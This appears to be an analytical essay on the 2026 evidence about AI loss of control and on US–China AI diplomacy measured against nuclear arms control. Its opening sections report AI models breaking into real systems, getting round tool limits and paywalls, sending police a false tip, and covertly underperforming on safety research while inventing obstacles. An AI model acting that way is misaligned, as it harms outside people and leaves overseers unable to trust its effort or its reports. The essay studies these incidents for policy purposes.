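Most of the year's evidence came from tests that went wrong. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents, and it later found a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an outside partner built the tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case as severe, though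 that result relies on Claude judging its own conduct reliably.

AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In all these tests, the testers had switched off the safeguards that come with Anthropic's public models.

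Milder cases occurred in other tests and in Anthropic's own daily work. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists four kinds. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Fortune reported that in one case Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

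OpenAI reported a different problem on 4 November in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then compared matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the capabilities version, and it did not disclose that it was doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance, and the company did not find its exact cause.

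The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, so the finding is not evidence of a model seeking power. But developers hope to use AI to make later systems safe, and they can't rely on that help if a model can hide how hard it is trying.

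### Why the evidence persuades some people and not others

People who already feared loss of control see these reports as early, mild versions of what they predicted, because the models pursued a narrow task past the limits people had set. Sceptics see the reports as evidence of badly run tests. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, argue that the hacking incidents resulted from poor security, and that talk of a runaway model shifts the blame from the company to its product.

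Anthropic's explanation supports both readings. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a failure of operational security, but also to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. A better-run test would have prevented the break-ins without removing either fault.

Evidence that both sides expected gives neither much reason to change its view. Suppose that incidents like these were 90 percent likely if AI will become uncontrollable, and 60 percent likely if it is a normal technology with ordinary faults. By Bayes' rule, someone who gave the first view a 10 percent chance of being right should raise that to 14 percent, and someone who gave it 1 percent should raise that to 1.5 percent. Hiroshima, by contrast, settled whether an atomic bomb could destroy a city, because nobody could explain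 the destruction any other way.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests that the disagreement is hard to resolve. It brought together 22 forecasters and AI experts, half of them worried and half sceptical. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. The researchers also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and bring the two groups closer together. The most useful was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The groups expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

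Some of the best evidence also stays secret. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers. That commercial concern is reasonable, but officials in Beijing would have to trust an American company about how quickly the danger is approaching.

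### Twenty-seven years of nuclear diplomacy against AI's pace

The main nuclear agreements came long after the first bomb.

| Step | Date | Years since Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima | August 1945 | 0 |
| First Soviet nuclear test | August 1949 | 4 |
| Cuban missile crisis | October 1962 | 17 |
| Partial test ban signed | August 1963 | 18 |
| NPT opened for signature | July 1968 | 23 |
| First US–Soviet limits on arsenals signed | May 1972 | 27 |

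The best-known measure of AI's pace is METR's "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the length of task, measured by how long people typically take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

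At that rate, doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year. Negotiators took 30 months to agree on the 1972 limits after talks opened in November 1969. In 30 months, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(30/3.6), or about 320, from 27 hours to more than four years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. If it does, an agreement that defines dangerous models by what the best ones could do when talks began would be out of date before anyone signed it.

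AI models' success at checkable tasks does not carry over fully to other work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

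Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he finds that the leading models of 1 September should have completed 26.7-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. In real work, the task length at that success rate was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark figure was 133 and 177 times too high. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had predicted.

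Naam reconstructed the 26.7-hour figure from another index, so the exact ratios may be unreliable. His general point is sound, because real work is messier than a benchmark. But AI that is reliable only on short tasks can still speed up research a great deal. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR's assessment of Anthropic found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research.

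A slower pace would ease the problem but not remove it. If the time horizon doubled only once a year, it would still grow almost sixfold in 30 months.

### What AI diplomats can borrow

AI agreements may take less time than nuclear ones did, because much of the nuclear delay came from having to invent safeguards, hotlines and rules for counting missiles. AI negotiators can start from that work. China has already placed AI within its foreign ministry's arms control department, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The United States has no single equivalent office.

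Governments can also move fast when their leaders want to. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the 1963 test ban in about ten days in Moscow, though their countries had already spent almost five years negotiating a broader ban. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. They did this without a treaty, and neither side inspected the other's withdrawals.

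Negotiations can still be slow even when there are earlier examples to learn from. The diplomats who negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention could study the IAEA and several US–Soviet treaties, but they took 12 years, from 1980 to 1992. They had to work out how to inspect a large civilian industry without exposing its secrets, and anyone drafting rules for data centres would face a similar problem.

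Hotlines and advance notices are the easiest nuclear arms control measures to adopt for AI, because neither side has to open its laboratories. Arms controllers call these voluntary steps confidence-building measures, and they make rivals less likely to misread each other. Verification takes longer to adopt, because several methods for checking a training run do not work yet. Diplomats could set up an AI hotline within months, but to agree on a training cap they both trust, the two sides would probably have to wait for better technology or rely on existing methods and tolerate some cheating.

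### American and Chinese talks in 2026

So far the United States and China have agreed only to an easy step. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, rather than AI, should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI got little attention when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* notes that Trump mentioned talks on shared safety standards, and that China announced a dialogue on AI without giving a date. The United States had made no similar announcement when CSIS published.

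By September, worry about catastrophic risks had moved AI to the top of the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Shortly before the visit, two experts from a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University published proposals modelled on nuclear safeguards. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or other vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University called for explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons, and a military hotline for AI incidents. He also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same phrase for different practices.

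US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that both sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended that week without a formal AI agreement.

Late that night, the White House published a list of outcomes that included a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) China confirmed both. Neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel. By 17 November, they had not announced who would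 staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these measures as confidence-building rather than arms control because they would not slow either country's AI and have no verification or enforcement. They could still prevent a war. If an American AI system attacked a Chinese network by mistake, Washington could use the channel to explain before Beijing retaliated.

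A hotline is useful only if someone answers it. AsiaOne cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who notes that Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023 after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. She explains that they will not talk until their top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. In an exchange of automated cyberattacks, the two sides might have only minutes to act.

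The channel could also make warnings more believable. An American warning about a model that had escaped its developers would reach Chinese leaders directly, and they might take it more seriously than a company's blog post. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep people in charge of them. Experts who agreed on how to test for loss of control would at least be discussing the same results.

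Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. Trump told other leaders there that he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

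The next day, Bessent said in an interview that the two presidents had agreed people should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. This extends the 2024 principle beyond nuclear weapons, but it restricts how armed forces use AI rather than what companies may train. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

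That remark treats the danger as coming from the other side's AI, which is a reason to race. China, for its part, suspects that Washington will use AI safety as a pretext for technological barriers. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
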